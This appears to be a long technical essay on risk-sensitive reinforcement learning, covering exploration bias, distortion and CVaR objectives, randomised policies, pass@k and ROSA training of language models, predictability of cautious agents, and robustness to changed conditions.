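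If the exploration rate ε is 1/t in round t, an agent whose total stays negative from round 100 to round 10,000 will try the risky action only about 2.3 times on average. Haupt and Narayanan proved that if ε shrinks to zero slowly enough that the agent never stops exploring, the probability of choosing the safe action approaches one. Even if ε stays at 0.01, the standard formula for a walk with different speeds on each side of zero implies that the agent will favour the risky action only about 7% of the time in the long run.

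The proof requires a safe action with a fixed reward and risky actions with symmetrically distributed rewards. In simulations, Haupt and Narayanan also found risk aversion with asymmetric rewards. When every good action had an uncertain reward, the agent favoured those with less variable rewards but did not choose them exclusively.

The agent eventually finds an action that is better on average, but this can take a very long time. In one simulation, the risky action gave a reward drawn uniformly from −1 to 1.2, which averages 0.1, yet the agent favoured a sure 0 for a long period. Haupt and Narayanan worry that lenders using such algorithms could refuse loans to applicants from groups with more variable credit records, even when those applicants are more likely to repay.

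One of two proposed corrections divides each reward by the square root of the probability with which the agent chose that action. A reward from an action with a 1% chance then counts ten times as much, which makes up for how rarely the agent tries it, and the walk spreads equally fast on both sides of zero. The agent eventually chooses two equally good actions equally often, provided ε shrinks more slowly than 1/√t. In simulations, the method failed when a third action was added. Dividing by the probability itself gives an unbiased estimate of the average reward, but it overcorrects and makes the agent risk-seeking.

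The other correction adds a bonus of ρ√(ln t / N) to each action's average, where N is the number of times the agent has tried that action and ρ is a constant. An action's bonus grows until the agent tries it again. With a large enough ρ, the agent makes risk-neutral choices among any number of equally good actions.

More complex agents can show a similar bias, though the cause may differ from the one in ε-greedy learning. *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes five agents with memory, trained on many problems that each offered one certain and one risky option. Their risk settings ranged from averse through neutral to seeking. The agents' choices mostly shifted in the intended direction, but the nominally neutral agent, with a setting of zero, appeared slightly risk-averse. An experimenter who compares a cautious agent only with a nominally neutral one may therefore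 underestimate how cautious it is.

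## Whether risk seeking leads to more varied behaviour

In a 2022 experiment with simulated robots, risk-seeking agents soon settled into a narrow range of behaviour, while risk-averse ones kept trying different actions. Researchers often expect the opposite, because extra weight on good outcomes should encourage an agent to try actions that might turn out well. Dabney and colleagues, for example, expected more varied behaviour from their risk-seeking Atari agent.

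A distortion can affect the variety of an agent's behaviour in two ways. The optimal policy under the distorted objective may be stochastic, and the distortion may lead the agent to try many or few actions during training before it settles on a policy. The same distortion can increase variety in the optimal policy and reduce it during training, or the reverse.

### When it pays to choose by chance

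Suppose an agent tosses a weighted coin at the start of each episode, then follows one policy with probability p and another with probability 1 − p. If F₁ and F₂ are the cumulative distributions of the two policies' returns, the mixture has the distribution pF₁ + (1 − p)F₂. Another formula for the distorted value is

M − ∫ h(F(z)) dz,

where M is the highest possible return and the integral runs from the lowest possible return up to M. If h is convex,

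h(pF₁ + (1 − p)F₂) ≤ p h(F₁) + (1 − p) h(F₂).

The formula subtracts the integral, so when h is convex, the mixture is worth at least the weighted average of the two policies' values. When h is concave, the mixture is worth at most that average, so it can never beat the better policy.

For example, suppose action A always pays 6, and action B pays 10 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. Under best-of-two, always choosing A scores 6 and always choosing B scores 6.4, but choosing A 43% of the time and B otherwise scores about 6.91. Mixing helps because A still pays 6 when B pays nothing. If one episode uses A and the other uses B, the better return averages 7.6. The agent cannot coordinate two independent episodes, so it chooses randomly to make them sometimes differ.

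Under worst-of-two, one episode of each is worth 2.4 and two episodes of A are worth 6, so the agent should always choose A.

| Objective | A alone | B alone | Best share of A | Value of the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of 2 | 6 | 1.60 | 100% | 6 |
| Neutral | 6 | 4.00 | 100% | 6 |
| Best of 1.5 | 6 | 5.35 | 71% | 6.24 |
| Best of 2 | 6 | 6.40 | 43% | 6.91 |
| Best of 3 | 6 | 7.84 | 23% | 8.08 |
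| Best of 8 | 6 | 9.83 | 7% | 9.85 |

Stronger risk seeking does not always mean more variety. The best-of-eight agent chooses B 93% of the time, because B alone almost always succeeds at least once in eight attempts. Mixing also lowers the average return, which is 4.86 for the best-of-two mixture and 6 for A.

A greedy distorted policy can't make this gain because it compares only single actions, so under best-of-two it would always choose B. Using such a policy is the usual way to make a distributional agent risk-seeking, and it excludes the one kind of variety that the objective favours.

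### Prospect theory and expected utility

Lepel and Barakat (2024) proved in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* that, under objectives based on cumulative prospect theory, sometimes only a randomised policy is optimal. Expected utility never requires one, because the expected utility of a mixture of two policies is the weighted average of their expected utilities.

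In their example, action A always gives a reward of 1, and action B gives 1.5 or 0 with equal probability. The distortion applies to the probability of getting more than a given reward. It multiplies probabilities up to 0.1 by five and then rises more slowly. Under this distortion, always choosing A is worth 1 and always choosing B is worth about 1.08, but choosing B 20% of the time and A otherwise is worth about 1.19.

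This distortion gives the best tenth of episodes half of the total weight. Choosing B 20% of the time makes the prize of 1.5 appear in exactly that tenth. Choosing B more often would add zeros without improving those episodes. The distortion is convex throughout when written as a function h of the cumulative probability, so the mixing result applies to this example. Prospect theory normally uses an inverse-S curve instead, which can also favour mixing when the policies differ mainly in their better outcomes, where the curve is convex.

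Lepel and Barakat also show that such an agent needs only the current state, the time and the reward collected so far to choose its actions. For any policy based on the full history, there is a randomised policy based on these three that produces the same distribution of total reward. An agent with exponential utility normally doesn't need to remember its rewards, but it may have to once the objective also distorts probabilities.

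### Nested objectives with several distortions

Nested objectives follow the same rule as long as they apply a single concave distortion. Cheng and Jaimungal (2022), in *Distributional dynamic risk measures in Markov decision processes*, proved that an agent can then perform optimally without randomising. They remark that a nested measure based on exponential utility promotes randomised actions, but their inequality for it implies that a mixture of actions never has a lower risk than the best single action.

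Randomising can help a cautious agent when the objective takes the lowest of several distorted values. *Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models* (2012) illustrates this with a patient who can wait for an organ transplant or have one now. Waiting carries a 0.118% risk of death each month. The transplant carries a 9.2% risk, but a successful one leads to a longer life, valued in the model at 515 months. The probabilities do not describe a real disease.

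The objective is the average minus the average shortfall below it. This equals the lowest value, over all levels t, of

(1 − t) × average + t × CVaR at level t.

Each formula in this family is a distorted value with a concave h, and the lowest one has t equal to the probability of ending up below the average. The best fixed rule is to have the transplant immediately, but a patient who can randomise does better by waiting with probability 0.9873 each month and having the transplant with probability 0.0127. This patient waits about six years on average. Solving the model's equation gives values of about 428 months for the randomised policy, 425 for an immediate transplant and 424 for never having one.

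The gain comes from scoring the whole mixture at one level t, the level that gives it the lowest score. The transplant alone scores lowest at t = 0.092 and waiting alone at about t = 0.0012, so no single level is the least favourable for both actions.

Robust decisions have the same structure. *Distributionally robust stochastic optimal control* (Shapiro and Li, 2024) describes a game in which a controller picks an action while nature picks a probability distribution from a permitted set. Randomising can help the controller because nature has to choose before seeing which action is drawn.

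Learning a randomised policy is harder, because the value of a random mix of actions isn't the average of the actions' values. In *Distributional Method for Risk Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Jaimungal and Martin train a network to predict the average amount by which costs exceed each of many thresholds. For a mix of actions, this average excess is the weighted average of the excesses for each action, so the agent can learn them one action at a time and then search for the best mix. They tested the method on random problems with four states and four actions, where they could check the learned values by brute force.

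### Six tasks with simulated robots

The mixing result suggests that risk-seeking agents should have more random policies than agents with a single concave distortion. *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues, 2022) found the reverse during training. The experiments used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move among randomly placed obstacles. Two robots, a simple point and a car with two driven wheels, each had three tasks: reaching a series of goals, pressing a series of buttons and pushing a box to a series of places. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, and the robot lost a small amount of reward at every step with an adverse event.

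Markowitz and colleagues compared four objectives: the average reward, a prospect-theory objective, and the Wang distortion with η = 0.5 (risk-averse) and η = −0.5 (risk-seeking). They trained every agent with five random seeds. The training algorithm sorted each batch of 30 episodes by total reward and weighted each episode by the slope of h at its rank.

The risk-averse agents had the highest policy variance, collected the most reward and incurred the lowest costs in the three tasks where Markowitz and colleagues plotted all four objectives. They also published these test results, with the Wang score at η = −0.5 as the risk-seeking score:

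| Training objective | Point robot, goals: average | Same: risk-seeking score | Car, buttons: average | Same: risk-seeking score | Point robot, box: average | Same: risk-seeking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 15.6 | 18.5 | 11.5 | 16.0 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| Risk-seeking | 11.0 | 14.0 | 8.7 | 13.8 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| Risk-averse | 17.9 | 20.2 | 16.7 | 20.7 | 9.3 | 11.8 |

The risk-seeking agents did worst even on the risk-seeking score, which they were trained to maximise. On the goal task they scored 14.0, while the risk-averse agents scored 20.2 without being trained to maximise it. A perfectly trained risk-seeking agent would by definition have the highest risk-seeking score, so these agents must have stopped well short of the optimum. The prospect-theory agents did about as well as the neutral ones.

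Markowitz and colleagues also compared the risk-averse agents with two standard policy gradient methods, PPO and TRPO. With η = 0.5, the risk-averse agents earned more reward at lower cost in five of the six tasks, and with η = 0.25 they did so in the sixth. In another experiment, the training algorithm adjusted the penalty for adverse events to keep costs at a set limit. At that limit, the risk-averse agents earned more reward than every other method in all six tasks.

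### Why caution kept the policies random

Markowitz and colleagues explain the difference through the way a policy becomes less random. Their policies draw each control signal a from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. During training, each draw changes σ in proportion to

((a − μ)²/σ² − 1) × advantage,

where the *advantage* measures how much better than expected things went after that action. When an action close to the mean goes well, σ shrinks. When it goes badly, σ grows. Usual actions tend to go better than unusual ones as the agent learns, so σ normally falls. They argue that extra weight on bad episodes slows this fall, since those episodes contain more disappointments. Extra weight on good episodes should speed it up.

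They support the argument by noting that the first factor is negative for about 68% of draws. But that does not prove it, because the factor averages zero over all draws, with an average of about −0.71 for the 68% within one standard deviation of the mean and about +1.53 for the rest. Extra weight on disappointments therefore widens the policy only if, in the bad episodes, the agent's usual actions did worse than its unusual ones.

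Risk aversion could easily lead to more varied behaviour than risk seeking in tasks full of obstacles. If a robot habitually drives through a hazard, its usual action produces its worst results. Weighting bad episodes more heavily focuses training on the situations where its habits fail, while weighting good episodes reinforces those habits where they already work. Markowitz and colleagues make a similar point about what training focuses on. Once the risk-averse agent fixes one weakness, the extra weight shifts to its next-worst episodes.

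They concede that randomness can't be the whole explanation, because FOCOPS, one of the methods they compared under a cost limit, kept its policies more random than their own method did but earned less reward.

The training rule probably contributed too. It weights each episode by the slope at its own rank, a shortcut that Pachal and colleagues also used and that doesn't generally follow the gradient of the distorted value. Suppose an agent tries three actions equally often, and they always return 0, 9 and 10. Markowitz and colleagues' simplest version of the rule subtracts the average return, then reinforces the 9 by 5.3 under both worst-of-two and best-of-two. It reinforces the 10 by only 2.4 under worst-of-two, but by 12.2 under best-of-two. The exact gradient would reinforce the 10 more than the 9 in both cases. The shortcut therefore makes a cautious agent slow to commit to its best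 action and a risk-seeking agent quick to do so. Once the agent has almost stopped choosing the action that returns 0, the cautious rule also reinforces the 10 more.

### Too much caution and one-sided optimism

More caution improves exploration only up to a point. Markowitz and colleagues varied η on one of their button tasks and found similar rewards over a broad range around 0.5. At higher values of η, the agent ignored good outcomes too much and its reward fell.

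The extreme form of this problem is blindness to success, which Moghimi and Ku suspected in their spacecraft landing task. Ido Greenberg and colleagues named it in 2022 and suggested training on all episodes at first, then gradually tightening the CVaR level. The Wang distortion with η = 0.5 still gives the better half of episodes 31% of the weight, which may explain why it helped in Safety Gym while pure CVaR training did poorly on the landings.

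Constant risk seeking has a different weakness. An agent that explores by choosing actions with highly variable returns may be responding to chance in the environment instead of gaps in its knowledge. Suppose one action always returns 5 and another returns 9 or 0 with equal chances. A greedy best-of-two agent values the gamble at 6.75 and keeps taking it even after thousands of attempts, when it has nothing useful left to learn about either action and a bonus for unfamiliar actions would have faded.

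Taehyun Cho and colleagues warned in 2023 that risk-seeking optimism can bias the data an agent collects. In their method, the agent draws its risk criterion at random, so it sometimes avoids risk and sometimes seeks it, and the randomness fades until the objective is risk-neutral. The variety in behaviour comes from changing the agent's risk attitude.

### The best policy and the path to it

If the return equals a single control signal drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the Wang value is μ − ησ. Exact training would therefore lower σ for a risk-averse agent and raise it for a risk-seeking one, which is the opposite of what happened with the robots in Safety Gym.

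The robots' final tests fit this account. Markowitz and colleagues had each robot take its most probable action instead of sampling from its policy, and the risk-averse agents still did best. Random actions had helped these agents find good behaviour during training but were not needed to carry it out. The risk-seeking agents settled on a narrow range of actions before finding behaviour that would have scored higher even on their own objective.

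Researchers could check this by taking a robot trained with η = 0.5 and training it further with η = −0.5. If poor exploration caused the risk-seeking agents' low scores, the robot should keep or improve its risk-seeking score of about 20 on the goal task. If the score fell towards 14, the training rule would be causing the problem even when the agent starts from good behaviour.

### Language models that get several attempts

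Language models offer a practical reason to want variety. A developer can sample several answers to a problem and keep the best, for example the one program that passes its tests. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a single answer is correct with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, is the distorted value under best-of-k when a correct answer has a return of 1 and a wrong one has a return of 0. Training on pass@k is therefore risk-seeking, but it does not necessarily make the model's answers more diverse. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* that a single reward function always has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic. A model that gives the same correct answer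 every time already has a pass@k of 1. The robot-style gamble between A and B is different because the same action can have different outcomes.

The gradient on a single problem leads to a similar conclusion. It equals

k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ × (gradient of p),

so it points in the same direction as ordinary training and differs only in size. Suppose a model has one adjustable score per answer and gives one correct answer 30% of the time and another 10%. Under both objectives, the score of the more common answer rises three times as fast, so the model drifts towards it. Pass@k training slows down sharply as p rises, however, and may preserve some variety simply by stopping earlier.

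The effect on a whole set of problems is larger. With k = 8, a problem that the model solves 1% of the time gets about 120 times as much weight as one it solves half the time. Pass@k also favours spreading success across problems, so a risk-seeking distortion within each problem acts like risk aversion across them. For example, a model that solves each of two problems half the time has an average pass@8 of 0.996, compared with 0.5 for a model that always solves one and never the other, although both are correct half the time on a single attempt.

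Markowitz and colleagues saw a related effect in a small pilot on ten families of robot tasks. They ranked episodes from all the tasks together, so a risk-averse weighting emphasised tasks where the agent received little reward. Over three seeds, this weighting performed significantly better than standard training.

### Uncertainty about the reward

GX-Chen and colleagues train on several possible reward functions so that the optimal policy is diverse. Their framework, ROSA (Randomized Objectives, Set Actions), samples n answers, finds the best score among them under each reward function, and averages these scores. Each function might represent one reading of an ambiguous request.

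The diversity in ROSA comes from combining best-of-n with a reward function that all n answers share. Suppose there are two possible answers and two equally likely reward functions, each of which makes a different answer right. A model that always gives the same answer has a ROSA score of 0.5, however many copies it produces, because all of them are right or wrong together. With n = 2, a model that gives each answer half the time scores 0.75. If the reward function were instead drawn independently for each answer, every policy would score 0.75 and variety would bring no benefit.

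When each reward function accepts a different single answer and all are equally likely, GX-Chen and colleagues proved that the best policy gives every accepted answer equally often. This holds for any n of at least 2. They also derived a formula for unequal probabilities. If three reward functions have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the best policies are:

| Answers per prompt | Share of each answer | Average reward of a single answer |
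|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 67%, 33%, 0% | 0.50 |
| 8 | 41%, 35%, 24% | 0.38 |

GX-Chen and colleagues write that their method achieves diversity without sacrificing expected reward. That is true when the accepted answers are equally likely to be right, but in this example a user who reads only one answer does worse as n grows.

Other ways of encouraging variety can also reward wrong answers. An entropy bonus, which rewards the model for randomness, keeps some probability on every answer, including very bad ones. Another common method multiplies each answer's reward by how much that answer differs from the rest. Under this method, a set of eight samples with four copies of a correct answer and four wrong answers gets a total score of 2.3, while eight copies of the correct answer get 0.

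With eight sampled answers, ROSA's learning signal almost disappears once a model satisfies a reward function half the time. An answer earns credit only if removing it would lower the best score, and at that success rate a correct answer is the only correct one among the eight less than 1% of the time. GX-Chen and colleagues also tested a softer version of the maximum, which gives every answer some credit. For m equally likely reward functions, they suggest sampling at least 2 but fewer than 2m answers.

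ROSA was first tested on a small network that had to output integers. One reward function favoured integers with the same parity (odd or even) as the last number in the prompt, and the other favoured the opposite parity. The two rewards cancelled out on average, so the network learned nothing from ordinary training. With ROSA, it learned to produce both kinds of answer, and its first attempt satisfied a given reward function about half the time.

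A larger test used Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, on mathematics problems. Four reward functions each required a correct answer within a different length range, from under 400 characters to over 4,000. Ordinary training produced mostly answers of 400 to 1,600 characters. The ROSA models produced answers in all four ranges with the same overall pass@k.

In the last experiment, eight judges scored each answer, but only six, three or one of them had the right solution, depending on the setup. ROSA was more robust to the wrong judges than ordinary training, and its models had a higher pass@k on problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. It also beat two cautious methods, but that comparison is less informative than it looks, because one of them used the lowest of the eight scores, and a single mistaken judge could reduce a correct answer's score to zero.

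## Whether risk-averse agents are easier to predict

A risk-averse agent avoids gambles, but whether this makes it easier to predict depends on what someone wants to predict. The owner of a delivery robot may want its returns to be similar in every episode. Someone who works beside the robot wants it to act the same way whenever it is in the same situation. A safety engineer who knows the robot's objective wants to work out what it will do somewhere new. Risk aversion can make prediction easier for one of these people and harder for another.

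### Whether returns vary less

Most risk-averse distortions improve the bad episodes and do not penalise spread. If returns are normally distributed, the two amount to the same thing, since the Wang distortion then subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation. With lopsided distributions they can come apart:

| Option | Possible returns | Average | Standard deviation | CVaR at 0.1 | Best of two |
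|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 21 (0.9), 11 (0.1) | 20 | 3 | 11 | 20.9 |
| Wide | 26 (0.5), 12 (0.5) | 19 | 7 | 12 | 22.5 |

The neutral agent takes the narrow option. The CVaR agent takes the wide one because its worst return is slightly better. The risk-seeking best-of-two agent also takes the wide option. Raising that option's return of 26 to 1,000 would make its returns far more erratic without changing its CVaR. A worst-of-two agent takes the narrow option, which it values at 19.1 against 15.5 for the wide one, so the two risk-averse agents choose differently.

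Risk seeking can also reduce the spread of returns. Suppose one option returns 29 with probability 0.1 and 19 otherwise, while another returns 28 or 14 with equal probability. An agent that maximises the average of its best tenth of episodes chooses the first option, because 29 is higher than 28. A risk-neutral agent chooses the second, which varies more but has a mean of 21 rather than 20.

A designer who wants steady returns has to penalise unusually high returns as well as low ones. In *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Liu and Wei (2026) trained agents to trade an index of American shares under several objectives. One objective was the gap between the average losses in the worst and best tenths of outcomes. Its distortion function h rises and then falls, so the objective is not a distorted value in the usual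 sense. When the agent trained on this objective was already wealthy and the price was low, it tended to hold no shares, which avoided extreme profits.

Ordinary risk aversion makes returns less variable when the same exposure produces both the gains and the losses. In Moghimi and Ku's trading task, the gap between the average return in the best half of episodes and the average in the worst fifth was 4.19 for the risk-neutral whole-episode agent and 1.12 for the agent trained on CVaR at 0.2.

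### Whether the agent repeats its actions

A risk-seeking agent may do best by choosing at random. One example is the best-of-two agent that picked one action 43% of the time and the other 57%. An observer who always guesses the more common action will be right 57% of the time, and more information about the agent's past will not improve the guess.

An agent with a single concave distortion does not need to randomise, but under a whole-episode objective its choice may depend on the rewards it has already collected. In the coin example where heads paid 7, the best CVaR plan was to take a sure 4 after heads and gamble after tails. Someone who sees only the current choice will predict it wrongly half the time, but will always be right if they also know the earlier rewards. The choices of risk-seeking agents with whole-episode objectives can depend on past rewards in the same way.

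Liu and colleagues' trading agents show this dependence on a larger scale. At the same share price, an agent might buy or sell depending on its current wealth. The agent trained on CVaR at level 0.1 bought mainly when the price was low and its wealth was low to moderate.

An agent's behaviour can also depend on its risk level, which an observer may not see. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained agents on a grid with a safe exit in one corner and, in the opposite corner, an exit with a larger reward, surrounded by cells that gave a penalty of 2 half the time. Returns from the risky exit became more frequent as the CVaR level rose. To predict an agent's behaviour, an observer would therefore need to know its CVaR level as well as its position and past rewards.

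Greedy and nested agents normally choose from the current state alone, so they are easier to predict in this sense, whether they are risk-averse or risk-seeking. Trained agents can still depart from the theory. In *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, the risk-averse agents chose almost at random between a certain and a risky option across a wide range of payoffs. The researchers hypothesise that these agents act as if they face an opponent, against whom being unpredictable helps, but they didn't test this. Their risk parameter is not a distortion function, but Markowitz and colleagues also found that their risk-averse robots had the more random policies during training.

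### Working out a choice from the objective

An observer who knows an agent's objective, its risk level and the odds can often calculate what it will do. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Han, He and Liu, 2025) gives a simple example, a betting game in which the agent sees how many of ten coins landed heads. Each coin has a 60% chance of heads. The agent can bet a dollar that the next ten will show more heads, bet a dollar that they will show fewer, or abstain. A tie counts as a loss.

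The neutral agent abstains only after six heads. An agent using nested CVaR at level 0.5 also abstains after five or seven heads. After seven heads, a bet on fewer heads loses with probability 0.38, so the worst half of its outcomes averages −$0.53. After eight, the probability of losing is 0.17 and the worst half averages +$0.33, so the agent bets.

For a pure distortion, though not for every utility curve, the same calculation holds at larger stakes. But the observer needs more information than for a neutral agent, whose choices depend only on averages. Near the point where the agent's choice changes, a small error about the odds leads to a wrong prediction. Rigter showed that policies with different averages can share the best possible CVaR, so even perfect knowledge may not be enough to predict the action.

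Knowing only that an agent is risk-averse can mislead an observer about what it will do. *Risk Perspective Exploration in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared agents in combat scenarios from the video game StarCraft. The risk-averse agents attacked more, while the risk-seeking ones spent more time moving around. An observer who expected a cautious agent to hang back would have been wrong, possibly because attacking had the best worst-case outcome.

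### What CVaR guarantees when probabilities change

The safety engineer may not know the odds in the new place. CVaR gives some protection here, which is clearest from an equivalent definition called its *dual form*. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, used it to connect risk aversion with errors in a model. For a return G,

CVaR at level a = min E[ξG], over all weights ξ with 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/a and E[ξ] = 1.

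An imaginary opponent multiplies the probability of each episode by the weight ξ to make the average return as low as possible, but ξ cannot exceed 1/a. In the crowded hall at level 0.5, the limit is 2. The opponent doubles the chance of getting stuck from 0.2 to 0.4, assigns the remaining 0.6 to the return of 10, and reduces the probability of the return of 20 to 0. The average return is then 6, which is the CVaR.

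The robot's average return in the hall will therefore be at least 6 under new conditions, as long as the rewards are unchanged and no kind of episode becomes more than twice as likely. A similar guarantee holds for any policy with a known CVaR, including one trained only for its average return. Risk-averse training is useful because it searches for policies with a higher guaranteed average return.

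Chow and colleagues proved that the limit applies to the whole episode, so if probabilities change at several steps, the product of the factors must stay within it. At level 0.1 the limit is 10, which allows three events to each become twice as likely (a factor of 8) but not four (a factor of 16). *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bases a training method on the same idea of a limit shared across the steps of an episode.

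This budget covers a smaller increase in risk when a hazard recurs. In the earlier 100-step example, with a 1% chance of a loss at each step, the whole-episode CVaR at level 0.1 was a loss of about 3.0. If the chance were above about 3% at every step, the average loss would exceed 3.0. A tenfold limit on whole episodes thus covers only a threefold increase in a hazard that is present throughout, whereas nested CVaR at the same level covers a tenfold increase.

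The guarantee also doesn't cover hazards that never occurred in training, because multiplying a probability of zero still gives zero. It ensures a minimum average return in the new conditions, but no minimum for the worst episodes there. Ni and Lai (2024) address this second gap in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk*. To protect CVaR at level a when probabilities may grow by a factor of K, their agent maximises CVaR at level a/K. For example, maximising CVaR at level 0.1 protects CVaR at level 0.2 when probabilities may double. They state the limit K for single transitions, but these factors multiply over an episode, so the rule is safe only if K limits how much the probability of a whole episode can grow.

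If a risk-seeking agent's objective is the average of its best episodes, the dual form uses the changes that most raise the agent's average return, instead of those that most lower it. The agent's score is therefore the highest average it could get under such changes, and doesn't provide a lower bound.

### From the lava world to walking robots

In an early test of changed conditions, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) trained two standard agents, Rainbow and A2C, to cross a bridge over a lake of lava, then moved the bridge up or down by one cell. The test included no risk-averse agents. The agents' average returns in the new layout were −72.5 and −78.5, although reaching the goal gives a reward of 50 and each step subtracts only 1. Some agents ran straight into the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode.

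Leike and colleagues suggested that a risk-sensitive agent might keep as far from the lava as possible. A distortion alone would not produce this behaviour. The training map never varied and each move always had the same result, so each fixed route had only one possible return, which has the same value under every h. Rainbow learned a return distribution, but a distortion would have had no spread to act on. The designer would have to add randomness to the training, for example by making the agent slip occasionally.

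Singh, Zhang and Chen (2020), in *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, trained three simulated walking or running robots at several CVaR levels, then added random noise to the robots' motor commands. They ran 1,000 episodes for each of five training runs. With one robot, every risk-averse policy beat the risk-neutral one at all noise levels. With the other two, the best CVaR levels were 0.9 and 0.5. The risk-averse policies also did better without any noise, so some of their advantage must come from better training rather than robustness to noise.

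In a newer study, *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zeng and Dixit (2025) found more mixed results. They trained a four-legged robot on flat ground in simulation. Their agents maximised average return while keeping CVaR above a moving threshold, rather than maximising a distorted value directly. Zeng and Dixit compared five CVaR levels and a neutral policy in eight unfamiliar conditions.

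The most cautious level, 0.05, had nearly twice the neutral policy's average and CVaR when the robot's speed readings drifted or its commands arrived late. Lower levels also did better on rough ground and under random pushes. But level 0.25 was best with altered friction or outdated sensor readings, and the neutral policy was best on a slope and with altered joint strength. On a real robot, with 15 trials per setting, the success rates and rewards per second were:

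| Policy | Flat ground | Ramp | Turf hiding soft cones |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR 0.05 | 100%, 1.05 ± 0.20 | 55%, 0.95 ± 0.35 | 85%, 1.01 ± 0.13 |
| CVaR 0.25 | 100%, 1.31 ± 0.25 | 70%, 1.32 ± 0.32 | 60%, 1.14 ± 0.32 |
| Neutral | 100%, 1.35 ± 0.30 | 30%, 1.18 ± 0.46 | 55%, 1.09 ± 0.44 |

The cautious policies' rewards varied less than the neutral policy's on all three surfaces, but their behaviour was not always easy to foresee. The robot with the most cautious policy stopped advancing when the researchers commanded full speed on the ramp and when a cone trapped its foot. Zeng and Dixit used a program that tried the policies and kept the one with the highest reward. On the turf, it did not keep the most cautious policy, which had the best success rate, because the reward didn't reflect the policy's safety.

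A method that used CVaR in a safety constraint had a larger advantage. *DiffCVaR* (2026) tested a simulated robot with more obstacles than in training, or with larger ones. The method succeeded in 88.2% of runs with more obstacles and 95.2% with larger ones, compared with 42.4% and 49.6% for ordinary reinforcement learning. However, another CVaR-based controller in the comparison did slightly worse than ordinary reinforcement learning, so CVaR alone cannot explain the result. The successful method also took more than twice as long per run, and its arrival times were harder to predict because they varied much more (a standard deviation of 7.4 against 1.3 with extra obstacles).

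Caution about bad luck also differs from caution about a wrong model. Han and colleagues trained agents on the betting game and on a stock-ordering task, then changed the odds. In the worst of the new conditions, nested CVaR alone usually did worse than their method, which also applies a risk measure to uncertainty about the probabilities. Their method had some advantage even when it treated that uncertainty neutrally, so faster learning probably contributed. In the ordering task, a lower CVaR level made the agent reorder sooner but left its target at eight units. One method designed for wrong models lowered the target to seven.

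### When behaviour depends on rare events

All these predictions assume that the agent has estimated its return distribution correctly. This is harder at low CVaR levels, where the estimate depends on few episodes. Singh and colleagues' agents represented each distribution by 51 samples, so CVaR at level 0.1 would have depended on about five of them.

The two-route example, with a sure 7 on the long route and a 5% risk of a crash on the short one, shows the effect on behaviour. Under CVaR at level 0.35, the short route is worth 5.7, so the agent should take the long one. If it estimates the crash rate from 100 trips, it will see three or fewer crashes about 26% of the time and wrongly take the short route. A neutral agent should take the short route, and would switch only if it saw eleven or more crashes, which happens about 1% of the time.

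The true gap between the routes is similar for both agents (1.3 and 1.5), but the CVaR agent multiplies any error in the estimated crash rate by almost three. Two copies of it trained on different data could therefore choose different routes, and an observer who knew the objective and the true odds could not tell which route each copy would choose.

Zeng and Dixit had the same problem during training. They limited how far extreme returns could change the policy in one update, and a simpler version without this limit was unstable. Two methods that maximised CVaR directly also learned less from successful episodes.

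### Inferring a distortion from choices

An observer who doesn't know the objective can try to infer it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* works backwards from an agent's choices to the objective that best explains them. Liu and colleagues did this in July 2026 by asking simulated investors to choose between pairs of portfolios. Each question lists the losses at a series of quantiles. In their example, portfolio A ranges from a gain of 10 to a loss of 13, and portfolio B from a gain of 12 to a loss of 10. If losses change evenly between the listed points, the average losses are:

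| Objective | Portfolio A | Portfolio B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1.33 | 1.13 | B |
| CVaR at 0.3 | 8.33 | 9.17 | A |
| CVaR at 0.2 | 9.50 | 9.50 | either |
| CVaR at 0.1 | 11.00 | 9.75 | B |

A very cautious investor and a neutral one both choose B, so you can't tell them apart from one answer. Liu and colleagues' program starts with 19 equally probable candidate objectives. These include CVaR at these three levels, single quantiles and several measures of spread, but not the Wang distortion or worst-of-n. The program nearly always selects the question that best separates the two leading candidates. After each answer, it raises the probability of every candidate consistent with the choice.

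The simulated investors sometimes chose against their own objective. In one version, mistakes were more likely when the two portfolios were close in value. In the other, the investor chose correctly with a fixed probability of 0.9 or 0.6. The program identified the true objective in the reported tests, usually within about 100 questions.

The size of the updates makes this plausible. One answer changes the odds between two competing candidates by a factor of about 1.22, so reaching odds of 100 to 1 would take about 29 useful questions if the investor is right 90% of the time, and about 115 if 60%. Liu and colleagues also proved that the error eventually shrinks exponentially as long as the investor does better than chance. With their settings and 60% accuracy, however, the bound becomes informative only after more than a trillion questions, so the evidence for learning this quickly comes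 mainly from the simulations.

The program can also assign high probability to a wrong answer. When the true objective was CVaR at level 0.05, which was not among the candidates, the program gave CVaR at level 0.1 a probability close to one. The two objectives are similar, but CVaR at 0.05 gives twice as much weight to the worst 5% of outcomes.

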